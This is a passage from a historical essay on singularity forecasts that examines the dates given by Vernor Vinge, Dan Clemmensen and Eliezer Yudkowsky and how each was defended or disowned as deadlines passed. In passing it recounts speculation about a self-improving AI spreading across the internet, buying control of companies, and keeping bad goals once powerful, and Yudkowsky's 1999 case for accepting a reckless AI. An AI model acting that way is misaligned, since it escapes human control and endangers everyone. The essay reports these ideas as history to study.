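In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that he was wrong. Brand's summary of the evening, *Vernor Vinge*, reports that he began by saying he still thought a singularity in the next few decades was the most likely outcome. The notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), describe an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software.

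The failure begins with projects that try to exploit faster hardware and go wrong, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Attempts at total automation end in disaster, because human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics may have allowed it to continue. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving because its structure is simple and regular. By 2040, nerds in old people's homes are asking where the singularity is.

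Vinge also sketched what might follow over thousands of years. Civilisation might return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, settle into a long golden age, or go through repeated cycles of disaster and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age and urged people to build self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

Vinge described what people would see if he were wrong, such as failed software projects. This gave his critics something to look for, unlike the disclaimers Leland Jensen's followers had prepared in advance, which fitted any outcome. But Vinge gave no dates or amounts for these signs, so nobody can say how many failed projects would have refuted him.

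### "Are we on schedule?"

About halfway through the thirty years in Vinge's prediction, an interviewer for Norwescon, a science-fiction convention, quoted it to him and asked whether things were still on track. Vinge thought they were, but he gave the years 2005 and 2030 and did not mention 2023. This suggests that he regarded the window as his real forecast. He was not changing his dates, since he had published both the window and the thirty-year deadline in 1993.

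By 2010 his friends were asking the same thing. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) kept the window and offered some evidence for it. The fastest computers had passed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which matched Moravec's projections, and computer models had "taken over the sciences". He told the researchers he expected them to achieve everything AI optimists had ever hoped for. He added that if they didn't, the remaining problems would themselves be revelations.

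In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011), Ottinger asked Vinge whether he still expected the singularity within 20 to 30 years. Vinge replied that he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030, barring a catastrophe such as world nuclear war. A simple yes would have moved the date to between 2031 and 2041, the kind of drift Platt had complained about. Vinge also gave 2030 as the date in an interview covered by Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) and in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018).

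By 2018 Vinge's answer assumed that no catastrophe would intervene and that superhuman intelligence was possible, two conditions missing from the bracketed sentence of 1993. The first condition does little to protect the forecast, since nobody could credibly claim afterward that a nuclear war had happened when it hadn't. The second makes the forecast bolder. If a singularity is possible and should therefore happen by 2030, then reaching 2031 without one is evidence that it may be impossible, not just late. Vinge had made a similar claim elsewhere in the 1993 paper, where he wrote that the singularity would happen if it could.

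Other people sometimes stated Vinge's forecast more firmly than he had. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, collected opinions from scientists and engineers. In his own article, Horgan wrote that singularitarians expected human and machine intelligence to merge "no later than 2030, according to Vinge". Vinge had said only that he would be surprised by a later date. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told the magazine that he doubted a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in one. The report ended with Vinge, who did not change his mind.

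### After the thirty years

The thirty years ended in March 2023. Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). His window runs to the end of 2030, so his readers will have to explain the outcome.

Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, already lists the forecast as closed and incorrect because 2023 came without superhuman intelligence or the end of the human era. This is fair for the first deadline, since Vinge wrote that he believed superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years. But judging the whole forecast also requires the 2030 limit, which Vinge gave in the same paper.

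The literal claim in the abstract, about having the means, is harder to settle. If somebody builds a superhuman mind in 2029, mainly by running 2023 methods on more hardware, one could argue that the means already existed in 2023. If nobody ever builds one, the claim was false.

### How an expected date moves without a new forecast

A median date moves later as years pass without the predicted event. The following figures illustrate how far it can move in a window like Vinge's, though Vinge never gave such figures. Suppose a forecaster spreads a 90% chance evenly over the 25 years from the start of 2005 to the start of 2030, or 3.6% a year, and leaves 10% for later or never.

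By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without the event. The remaining three had 10.8% of the original probability and "later" had 10%, for a total of 20.8%. Dividing each by that total makes them add up to 100%, so the chance of "later" becomes 0.10 / 0.208, or about 48%. The table shows the same calculation at several points.

| If nothing has happened by | Chance of the event before 2030 | Chance of "later" | Median date |
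|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2005 | 90% | 10% | Late 2018 |
| End of 2014 | 84% | 16% | Late 2023 |
| End of 2023 | 68% | 32% | Spring 2028 |
| End of 2026 | 52% | 48% | Late 2029 |

The median moves by eleven years, although the forecaster has only crossed off the years that went by.

The figures depend on how the forecaster spread his probability at the start. If the window runs to the end of 2030, as Vinge's wording allows, the chance of "later" at the end of 2026 is about 42%. Vinge may also have given the early years little probability. *2020 utan lesz okosabb a gep nalunk*, TTE's Hungarian report of an interview he gave at 62, says he thought the singularity could come at any moment after 2020. If the forecaster puts the whole 90% in the ten years from 2020, the chance falls to 27%.

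Updating this way does not excuse the forecaster's error about the years that passed. In the first version, he gave only a 20.8% chance to the actual outcome, that nothing would happen by the end of 2026. A sceptic who was sure of that outcome gave it 100%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by almost 5 to 1. Vinge said only that he would be surprised, so nobody can measure how much probability he left for later.

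The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened. If AI has progressed rapidly in the meantime, he has reason to move some probability from "later" back into the remaining years.

### Where the upper limit stands in late 2026

As of October 2026, the window has a little over four years left, and Vinge set a high standard for the singularity. In his talks of 2007 and 2010, he defined it as creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that definition, a machine that beats everyone at mathematics does not qualify if people are still better at something else. In 1993 he had also said that the essence of the event was the "intellectual runaway", in which such minds drive further progress.

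AI systems now outperform most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they do not surpass people at everything, and people still decide what the laboratories build next. The failure that Vinge imagined in 2007 has not happened either. Demand for advanced chips has grown, and programmers hand more of their work to AI systems. In his April 2005 talk, Vinge listed neural networks among the biological models of programming and suggested that hardware might at last be good enough for them. This supports his view of the direction of progress, but does not show that the rest of what he predicted will arrive by 2030.

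Popular Science's obituary of Vinge, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, noted that many critics thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the full range of human abilities) was still out of reach, if not impossible. These expert doubts are already dated, because they were based on the systems of early 2024 and before.

Someone could also claim that the singularity has already happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in the 2008 report that it might come without anyone noticing. Vinge replied in the same report that people would have the most room to dispute whether it had happened if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, since there might be no explicit sign of it.

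Vinge had most of the grounds he needed to claim that the singularity had arrived unseen, as the Universal Link had claimed of its nuclear evolution. Computer networks were already among his four routes to the singularity, and in a September 2005 talk he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". In a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that the people connected by the web surpassed any elite in breadth and intelligence. Instead of making that claim, he told Orban that progress towards the singularity had continued without many great surprises, and ten years later he still gave 2030 as his limit.

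## The Extropian forecast of a singularity by 2006

Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who posted on the Extropians' mailing list, predicted that the singularity would happen within ten years of 1996. His deadline passed two decades ago, whereas Vinge's upper limit has not yet passed. Clemmensen defended the date publicly before it passed, so his reasons are on record.

### A decade from May 1996

Clemmensen, who worked on data communications equipment, told the list in October 1997 that he had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur within a decade, and called himself the most radical "singularitan". Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, quoted the remark and half-jokingly claimed the title for himself. When Clemmensen rejoined the list after a break, he gave the deadline as "no later than 2006" in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001) and said he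 still believed it. The forecast therefore expired at the end of 2006 at the latest.

In *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay dated 20 April 1996, a few weeks before the forecast, Clemmensen (1996) described how he thought the singularity would happen. He later lost his copy, but the Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept one and reposted it in 2002 on SL4, a newer mailing list about the singularity. Clemmensen expected the first superhuman mind to be a partnership between a computer system and one or more people. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions. The computer would store and retrieve information, do calculations, and show its results as moving pictures, like the video game Doom. The people would need only a joystick and a microphone to respond.

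Once this partnership was slightly better at technical invention than the cleverest human, it would rewrite its own software. Within hours it would be using every computer on the internet. It would then buy control of companies and have them make new machine tools, which would take three weeks at most. Clemmensen thought nobody could predict what came next.

Clemmensen preferred this route because it needed no new theory of the mind and because each tool along the way would be useful in itself. He thought existing hardware was probably good enough and the missing part was software. The essay names no year and contains no calculation of one. Clemmensen suggested that somebody list the possible approaches and estimate the time and effort each would take, but he had not done this himself, and he would have needed those estimates to arrive at a date.

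### "Any day now" and the other dates

Clemmensen used the phrase "any day now" for people who, like him, thought the singularity could come without further notice, and he was surprised to find Yudkowsky among them. Yudkowsky (1997) replied in the same thread that he meant this "more in the sense of potential than probability" and that he thought 2008 was the most likely year. Clemmensen said that finding Yudkowsky's work had made him feel less like a pseudo-religious nut.

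Most of the other dates were later, including the FAQ's 2035 and Vinge's upper limit of 2030. Broderick wrote in 1998 that a number of scientists expected the singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and he ruled out its happening in the next ten years.

Some members offered a method for estimating the date instead of naming a year. *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it"; LaTorra, 2003) quotes Dani Eder, who looked for the point at which computers become cheaper than engineers. He valued a machine that did one design engineer's work around the clock at $3 million, and estimated the brain's computing power at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). Computers would therefore have to cost between $30 and $30,000 per teraflop, and he added seven years for people to put them to use. These prices differ by a factor of a thousand,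 or about ten halvings. If prices halve every two years, his uncertainty about the brain alone makes the date uncertain by 20 years.

By January 2002, members were confusing one another's forecasts. When one member, Rafal Smigrodzki, referred to the singularity coming "as predicted in 2006", Yudkowsky answered that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had predicted that. Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, replied that he had thought the date was Yudkowsky's.

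### The defence of January 2002

Three days later, Clemmensen (2002) warned in *Re: We're stuck with each other* that people should be careful with the prediction because it was "arbitrary", but said he still believed he had been right. The date does seem arbitrary, since nothing in the 1996 essay gives a reason for choosing ten years over five or thirty. But a forecaster could excuse any date by calling it arbitrary, because he would be telling people in advance not to learn much from a miss. Clemmensen had gone further in 2001, when he mentioned having told someone to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead, which would have meant disregarding his own forecast until 2005.

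He next argued that, as far as he could tell, everyone else who had changed a prediction had chosen an earlier date, so opinion was moving towards his. Anyone could have checked this in 2002 by listing the forecasters and their revisions, but Clemmensen named none, and the same conversation included a likely counterexample. Smigrodzki had searched the archives and found that in January 2001 Yudkowsky gave a range of 2008 to 2025, so 2008, which Yudkowsky had once thought the most likely year, had become his earliest. Vinge had not changed his prediction.

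Even if the claim had been true, it would have been weak evidence. Nearly everyone's date was later than Clemmensen's, so almost any move to an earlier date was a move towards his. Someone who went from 2040 to 2030 would have moved closer to his forecast but still disagreed with it by 24 years.

Yudkowsky had used a similar trend in 1997 to get his date of 2008. He reckoned that the predicted date had moved from 2035 in 1980 to 2020 in 1995, one year earlier for each year that passed. In 1995 the predicted event was therefore 25 years away, and the gap was shrinking by two years annually, because the forecast moved a year earlier as each year passed. At that rate the gap would close in twelve and a half years. The calculation gives the year when the predicted date would be the current date, but the forecasters could all have been wrong.

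Clemmensen next argued that exponential change does not become obvious to most people until the singularity is nearly upon them. This is partly true, because a quantity that doubles every year is at only a sixteenth of its target four years before reaching it. But someone who knows the target and the doubling time can work out the date by then. Robert Bradbury (2002), who wrote on the list about genetics and computing, made much the same objection the next day in his reply, *Singularity and AIs*. He pointed out that processor speed, data storage and bandwidth were all following fairly predictable curves. He thought the signs were visible, but that most people did not know which ones to look for.

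Readers could have checked the argument in 2002 if Clemmensen had said which quantity mattered and how high it had to go. Without those details, anyone can use the same wording to defend any date still in the future, as someone in 2012 could have done for 2016.

Clemmensen was also imprecise about Moore's law. In an earlier post, *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) said that 20 more years of Moore's law would improve computers by a factor of a million. That would take 20 doublings, or one a year. At one doubling every two years, the improvement would be about a thousandfold.

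His last argument did not depend on the curve. In what he called the "phase change" model, people have already built a base of computers and networks rich enough to support a superintelligence, and only one breakthrough is missing. An individual or a small group could make it without warning, and the breakthrough needed gets smaller as the base improves.

Bradbury agreed with that last point but doubted that one breakthrough would be enough. He expected hardware on the scale of a human brain before 2006, but it would fill a room. Clever algorithms might make the AI ten or a hundred times faster, but it would then have to wait for people to build better machines, unless it had technology that could assemble matter to order. If it spread across the internet instead, slow connections would hold it back, and people who noticed might unplug their computers. Bradbury thought 2016 was a better date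 than 2006, but that year also passed without a singularity.

Computing capacity was growing in 2002, as the phase-change argument said, but that was the only part of the argument anyone could check at the time. Growing capacity does not show how large the missing breakthrough is, so the model fits every date equally well. Each year without a breakthrough should still have lowered confidence in 2006, as it does for Vinge's window. Suppose someone in May 1996 was 90% sure of a breakthrough within ten years, and gave it the same chance of arriving in each year that began without it. By January 2002 he should have been only about 63% sure, unless there had been encouraging news in the meantime. Clemmensen never gave such figures, but he ended his message more cautiously than he began it, calling 2006 a guess that was "not completely ridiculous".

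These arguments were reasons why a singularity might come without earlier signs, so none of them could defend the forecast once 2006 had ended without one. People could have used them equally well to defend a new date.

### Hanson's attempt to pin the claims down

There were also sceptics among the Extropians, and their most organised challenge to singularity forecasts was the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept. Clemmensen was among those Hanson invited, and several of the thirteen people who sent comments doubted the pace Vinge expected. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would have to work with slow people and institutions. Alexander Chislenko observed that forecasters had extrapolated population, then energy use, then space travel and then computing, and had seemed to pick each one just as it was about to peak.

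Hanson asked why faster computers should make everything else speed up. In the selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he raised two facts that he thought counted against the idea. Progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and it had hardly accelerated over the last century, when computers became vastly faster. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to show an effect, and that this would change within a few decades. Hanson answered that, even so, total computing power would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge had described.

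The debate never settled the question. Hanson complained that members preferred to discuss their own versions of the singularity. Vinge then reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible after "another few years" of technical progress, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand. Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the singularity would happen but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them. This is a little hard on Vinge, who had published his hardware argument five years earlier, but it fairly describes those two weeks of debate.

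There is no known wager or prediction market from the list on the date of the singularity. The closest thing is a ranking of outcomes, without odds or a year, that Vinge introduced with the words "If I were betting", which he called a foolish thing to do. He put a very sudden takeoff first. His second choice was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity.

A simple bet would have been a poor one for Clemmensen. In his essay, he expected human economic activity to lose its meaning once the new mind appeared, so he could have won only when money no longer mattered. The way around this is for the sceptic to pay the believer at the start, and for the believer to repay him with interest after the date passes.

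### What the lists said in 2006

There is no known comment by Clemmensen, from 2006 or later, on his predicted date, and no known post marking the end of his ten years on extropy-chat or SL4, the lists that carried on the discussion. He may have conceded the point in a message that nobody has cited since, or told friends, or lost interest, and the lack of a known reply does not favour any of these explanations. His essay allowed that the new mind might hide itself at first, but there is no sign that he or anyone else used this to defend the forecast.

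People on the mailing lists were still discussing the singularity in 2006. In April, Yudkowsky (2006) invited the members of extropy-chat, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, to a conference on superintelligence in May, the month Clemmensen's ten-year forecast period ended. On 3 May, a member of SL4 asked Yudkowsky whether they should raise the alarm about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, without mentioning Clemmensen, that it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people predicting when one would arrive.

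### Why the Extropy Institute closed

On the same day, the Extropy Institute's president, Vita-More (2006), announced in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed". She listed the original goals as developing a philosophy for transhumanism, encouraging debate about improving the human condition, and building a culture of activists. None of these goals included or depended on a date. The institute would now promote the "proactionary principle", More's answer to the precautionary principle, which he thought too hostile to new technology.

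The institute had reason to present its closure as a success, and other accounts add less flattering causes. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, a former board member mentions a lack of financial support and being too far ahead of the times. Money was already short in 1999, when More wrote in *Re: META: New horizons for the Extropians list* that the institute lacked the resources for much of what it wanted to do. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006), by a writer who had come to the life-extension movement through the institute's forums, argues that the institute had effectively ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that it would not try to expand. The writer agreed that it had achieved its goals, since radical life extension had gone from small groups to the evening news.

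None of these accounts mentions a failed prediction. The announcement came in the same month as Clemmensen's deadline, but the institute had never adopted his date, and nothing in the record connects the two.

Members kept arguing about dates after the institute closed. In a November post to ExI Chat, *When will the singularity happen?*, Clark (2025) collected quotations from people he thought knew the most about AI. He wrote that if they were right, even Kurzweil's date was "way too conservative".

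## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute's early dates

By 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky was trying to bring about the singularity as well as predict it, and he based his dates partly on how soon he thought humanity would need it. He later disowned almost everything he had written in those years, but people still disagree about whether he ever admitted that the forecasts were wrong.

### A race against nanotechnology

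In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced a new web essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he calculated a date of 2021 in one version of the essay. He extrapolated hardware growth and assumed that better computers would speed up their own improvement.

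Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology sooner, meaning the kind that the engineer Eric Drexler had described, in which machines build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a version of the essay from about 1999, in which Yudkowsky gave Drexler's ballpark figure as 2013 and his own guess as "no later than 2010". He argued that laboratories could already position single atoms and make proteins to order, so a short message from the future would be enough to produce nanotechnology overnight. This resembles Clemmensen's argument about the one missing breakthrough. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the missing knowledge might fit on a floppy disk, but it doesn't indicate how long people would take to find it.

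Yudkowsky also expected the technology to kill nearly everyone unless somebody intervened. In January 1999 he wrote that its first uses would be "entirely destructive". He predicted that researchers would naively publish what they knew, and that someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how to get to superintelligence first. He wanted to start Good's intelligence explosion with a "seed AI", a program that would initially be less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. To see which technologies could come first, he estimated when each would arrive if research continued at its current pace and none of the others preceded it. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. To beat nanotechnology, uploading would have to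 arrive 30 years early, and he considered that basically impossible. AI would have to arrive only ten years early, and he thought investment could speed it up fairly easily. He therefore set 2010 as the target for the AI, but preferred 2005.

The need for speed shaped the rest of Yudkowsky's plan. He doubted that a private team could work fast enough, so he proposed that volunteers help write the core of the AI as open-source software, which companies would adopt to make programming cheaper. A nonprofit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the final stage of development. He guessed that getting started would take about $100,000. In case nanotechnology came first, he proposed designing survival stations in space, along with a crude AI, designed in advance, that could make up for its limited intelligence with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would supply.

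The deadline also affected how much risk he would accept. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about what kind of singularity people got. In an example with invented figures, nanotechnology has a 90% chance of killing everyone by 2010. A perfectly safe AI that is ready in 2015 gives humanity only a 10% chance of survival, because there would probably be nobody left to switch it on. A reckless AI that is ready in 2009 and stops the nanotechnology raises that chance to 50%, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone itself.

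### How a target became a forecast

In the *Plan*, 2010 was a target. Yudkowsky called it the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not the most likely date, and he allowed that both AI and nanotechnology might develop more slowly. By 2001 he was making the same distinction in *Staring Into the Singularity*. He wrote that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur, but that he would like it to happen in 2005. He thought he would have a reasonable chance with a hundred million dollars a year, a thousand times what he had thought necessary to get started.

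In 2001 the Institute, which had opened in July 2000, went beyond setting a target and predicted what would probably happen. It estimated that its final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", a passage Garfinkel also quotes. The Institute added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Still, the estimate was a prediction that could turn out false, whereas missing a target shows only that a project fell short.

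Yudkowsky had come to expect that the work would require less than he once thought. In a note added to the *Plan* after the Institute opened, he wrote that a private research team might be able to design a seed AI without open-source volunteers or a new industry. In early 2001 he wrote that he no longer pictured the singularity as a far-off celebration on the day the whole human race networked its computers to build the AI.

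The new estimate put the AI's arrival almost exactly when Yudkowsky needed it. He had thought that AI would take until 2020 if nobody hurried it, and that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010. The Institute now expected to finish its AI in 2008 or 2010. The earlier date could reflect the Institute's purpose, which was to speed up the work, rather than wishful thinking. But a careful reader in 2001 should have asked how much the need for an early date had influenced the estimate.

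In January 2002, Smigrodzki brought up Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast of 2008 to 2025, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not recall it. His range was now 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. Both ends had moved earlier, which gives some support to Clemmensen's claim about other people's revisions, but Yudkowsky could not have been deliberately correcting a range he had forgotten.

Some years later, Yudkowsky explained how he had arrived at the wider range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and he had moved the start three years earlier and the end five years later, until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. The January 2002 message contains both ranges, so he did not invent this account in hindsight. The method was poor because, as psychologists have found, people who adjust from a first guess usually stop too soon, which makes their ranges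 too narrow.

### Why he stopped hurrying

*The Singularitarian Principles* shows that by 2000 Yudkowsky was no longer sure that a superintelligent mind would automatically be super-ethical. He later stated the problem more precisely on his website, arguing that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the motives it started with, so the goals of the first self-improving mind may determine the future. If he was right, an AI built in a hurry with bad goals would keep them as it grew more powerful. He wanted a formal theory of how a mind could rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting.

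Yudkowsky still wanted to build an AI. On a recruiting page that Garfinkel dates to 2005 or earlier, he was looking for a few brilliant programmers to build one, using a theory that he said went considerably deeper than anything he had published. But he had changed his mind about what the work had to achieve before anyone ran the program.

In his autobiographical posts, as Garfinkel summarises them, Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to become very worried about AI with the wrong goals. He mainly faults the original plan for overlooking how hard and how important it was to get those goals right.

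The other reason concerned forecasting itself. In May 2006 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had only learned of research on heuristics and biases (mental shortcuts and the errors they cause) in 2003, and "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years". He was discussing the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. In one experiment, some professional analysts estimated the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

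His own story about nanotechnology had the same weakness. It required the technology to arrive by 2010, somebody to turn it into a weapon, every defence to fail, and the damage to kill everyone. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four happening is only 24%, although the whole story may sound more convincing than any single step.

Both reasons date from before the forecasts failed. The Institute's range began in 2005, and it thought 2008 and 2010 the most likely years. By 2000 Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that AI would be benevolent, and he discarded his old futurism in 2003. The Institute's public wording had also become vaguer by April 2004, when the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted its introduction as expecting smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades". The change of mission therefore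 cannot have been a response to the failed forecasts. Slow progress may have contributed, but Yudkowsky did not give that as his reason.

Yudkowsky began to doubt that AI would be kind before he changed his predicted dates for it. In January 2002, at least a year after his doubts began, he still thought AI would probably surpass people between 2008 and 2015.

Garfinkel could not establish when Yudkowsky stopped expecting nanotechnology to cause extinction by 2010. For anyone who still expected this, delaying AI to make it safer would have seemed very risky, as the invented figures above illustrate. The new mission makes most sense if Yudkowsky had come to fear nanotechnology less, or to think that a hurried AI would be just as deadly.

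### How badly the forecasts missed

Nobody had built Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by the end of 2010, and nobody has since. Nobody had built a transhuman AI by the end of 2020, the upper end of the Institute's range.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 65% chance on 2007 to 2015. His median was 2012, which he then moved to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and large new investments. Nanotechnology had not arrived by 2020, an outcome to which he had given at most a 5% chance. The evidence therefore favours a sceptic who was certain of that outcome over Yudkowsky by at least 20 to 1.

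Yudkowsky's distribution estimated how far away the technology was if research continued at its current rate. He could argue that research slowed down, but the slowdown would have to be very large to reconcile the estimate with what happened.

The AI estimate is harder to judge because the Institute gave no probability for its range. If it meant that the AI had a 70% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2020, it left up to 30% for other outcomes, and the evidence favours the sceptic by a little over 3 to 1. If it meant 90%, the ratio is at least 10 to 1. The Institute also made the estimate depend on funding without saying how much.

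### The notices on his website

Yudkowsky disowned all of his early writing. In a notice on his personal website, he told visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he did not share. On another page of the site, he called everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That page also lists his 2007 essay on the three schools of singularity thinking, so he was using this wording in 2007 or later.

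Only the second notice covers the range of 2005 to 2020 that Yudkowsky gave in January 2002. More importantly, neither notice specifies which claims were false, so someone who read only the notices could not tell whether he had changed his mind about ethics, programming languages or the end of the world.

### The dispute of 2022

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote most of his post after Yudkowsky published an essay treating extinction from AI as virtually certain. He worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because it was Yudkowsky's. He listed the nanotechnology forecast and the Institute's 2001 estimate as fairly clear misses. Most of his other examples concerned arguments that people still dispute, such as Yudkowsky's 2008 view that a small team with very little computing power could produce a sudden leap to superhuman AI.

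Garfinkel also quoted the Institute's 2001 documentation for Flare, a programming language for building AI. Its developers expected to solve problems in Flare that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. This was also a claim about the near future, and he thought it was greatly overconfident.

Garfinkel's most serious charge was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. In his autobiographical posts, Yudkowsky discussed his slowness to fear AI, which is a different mistake from expecting nanotechnology by 2010.

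One commenter compared the exercise to digging up someone's high-school essays, writing that Yudkowsky had been barely 20 and had disowned the texts many times since. His age is a good reason not to think badly of him, but a weaker excuse for the forecasts. He had helped to found an organisation because of his beliefs about nanotechnology, and had written in the *Plan* that he intended to spend his life making it real. The 2001 estimate was also an institute's published position, and donors might reasonably have relied on it.

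Another participant pointed out that disowning an opinion does not remove a bad prediction from one's record. Someone else answered that how a forecaster responds to a miss still matters, because readers should trust him less if he blames bad luck and would reason the same way again. Both are right, since the original forecast is evidence of how well Yudkowsky reasoned in 1999 and his response helps readers judge whether he reasons better now.

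The first commenter also complained that Garfinkel had picked only failures, and that anyone could write a similar post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the charity movement many readers belonged to. Garfinkel had already described his examples as "cherry-picked" and conceded that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. A list of failures cannot show how often someone is wrong, because even a forecaster who gets 95 out of 100 predictions right has five misses to list. But it can show how much each miss mattered, and Yudkowsky had planned his working life around these predictions.

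A commenter who admired Yudkowsky's originality objected on different grounds, arguing that people with clean records mostly have them because they never made big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The commenter thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then take his view of the world seriously. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker does not make someone's probabilities unusually reliable. The commenter's point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments but a poor one to adopt his dates, since a person can be among the first to notice a danger and still be badly wrong about when it will arrive.

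Garfinkel later published reflections on what he had got right and wrong. His main claim had been that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers. He conceded that he had not properly supported it, because he had barely weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience. While reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, he had formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He chose the examples that came to mind, then dropped the claim that they were representative when he realised he could not show it. He thought he might remove one of the disputed examples.

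He stood by the nanotechnology example. He thought the comparison with a school essay was wrong, because very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to deal with it and give years of their lives to the work. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was now making about AI, and added that pioneers sometimes reach a view early because they are too confident to wait for the evidence.

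### Whether he admitted the errors

Garfinkel's charge that Yudkowsky never acknowledged the misses is too strong. In the 2006 SL4 message, Yudkowsky criticised both his old beliefs about AI and the way he used to make forecasts. But he wrote it before 2010 and did not mention nanotechnology, so it cannot count as an admission that the nanotechnology forecast had failed.

Yudkowsky did admit to a failed forecast in an imaginary dialogue about AI timelines, which a commenter quoted during the dispute. In it, he brings up a "teenaged futurist", his younger self, who wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for an AI to transcend humanity was 2020, and that nanotechnological war would come before 2015. He praises the futurist for being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". However, he chose a milder forecast than "no later than 2010" and did not discuss what the error might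 imply about his present expectation of doom.

His excuse in the dialogue is also doubtful. When another character objects that the young man gave no probability distribution, Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did in 1999. But he had given one for nanotechnology in the *Plan*, which he was writing at about that time, and had argued there that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities". His nanotechnology distribution put nearly all of the probability in the wrong years.

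### Later refusals to name a year, and a bet

Yudkowsky has since become reluctant to give dates. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and he avoids turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. One participant in the 2022 dispute took this as a dismissal of all forecasting. Yudkowsky may be right that a precise number can make a vague hunch look better than it is, but without one, outsiders cannot measure whether his sense of timing has improved since 1999.

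Yudkowsky made an exception in January 2017, when he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI not sharing human goals would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at the start because, as with Clemmensen's forecast, the believer could not use his winnings if he turned out to be right. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

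The bet does not show how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he would not have to repay if everyone were dead. Someone who gave extinction only a modest chance might accept those terms, and so might someone who was nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky also had a half-joking reason to bet, which was that Caplan was known for winning his bets and he hoped Caplan would win this one too.

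## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

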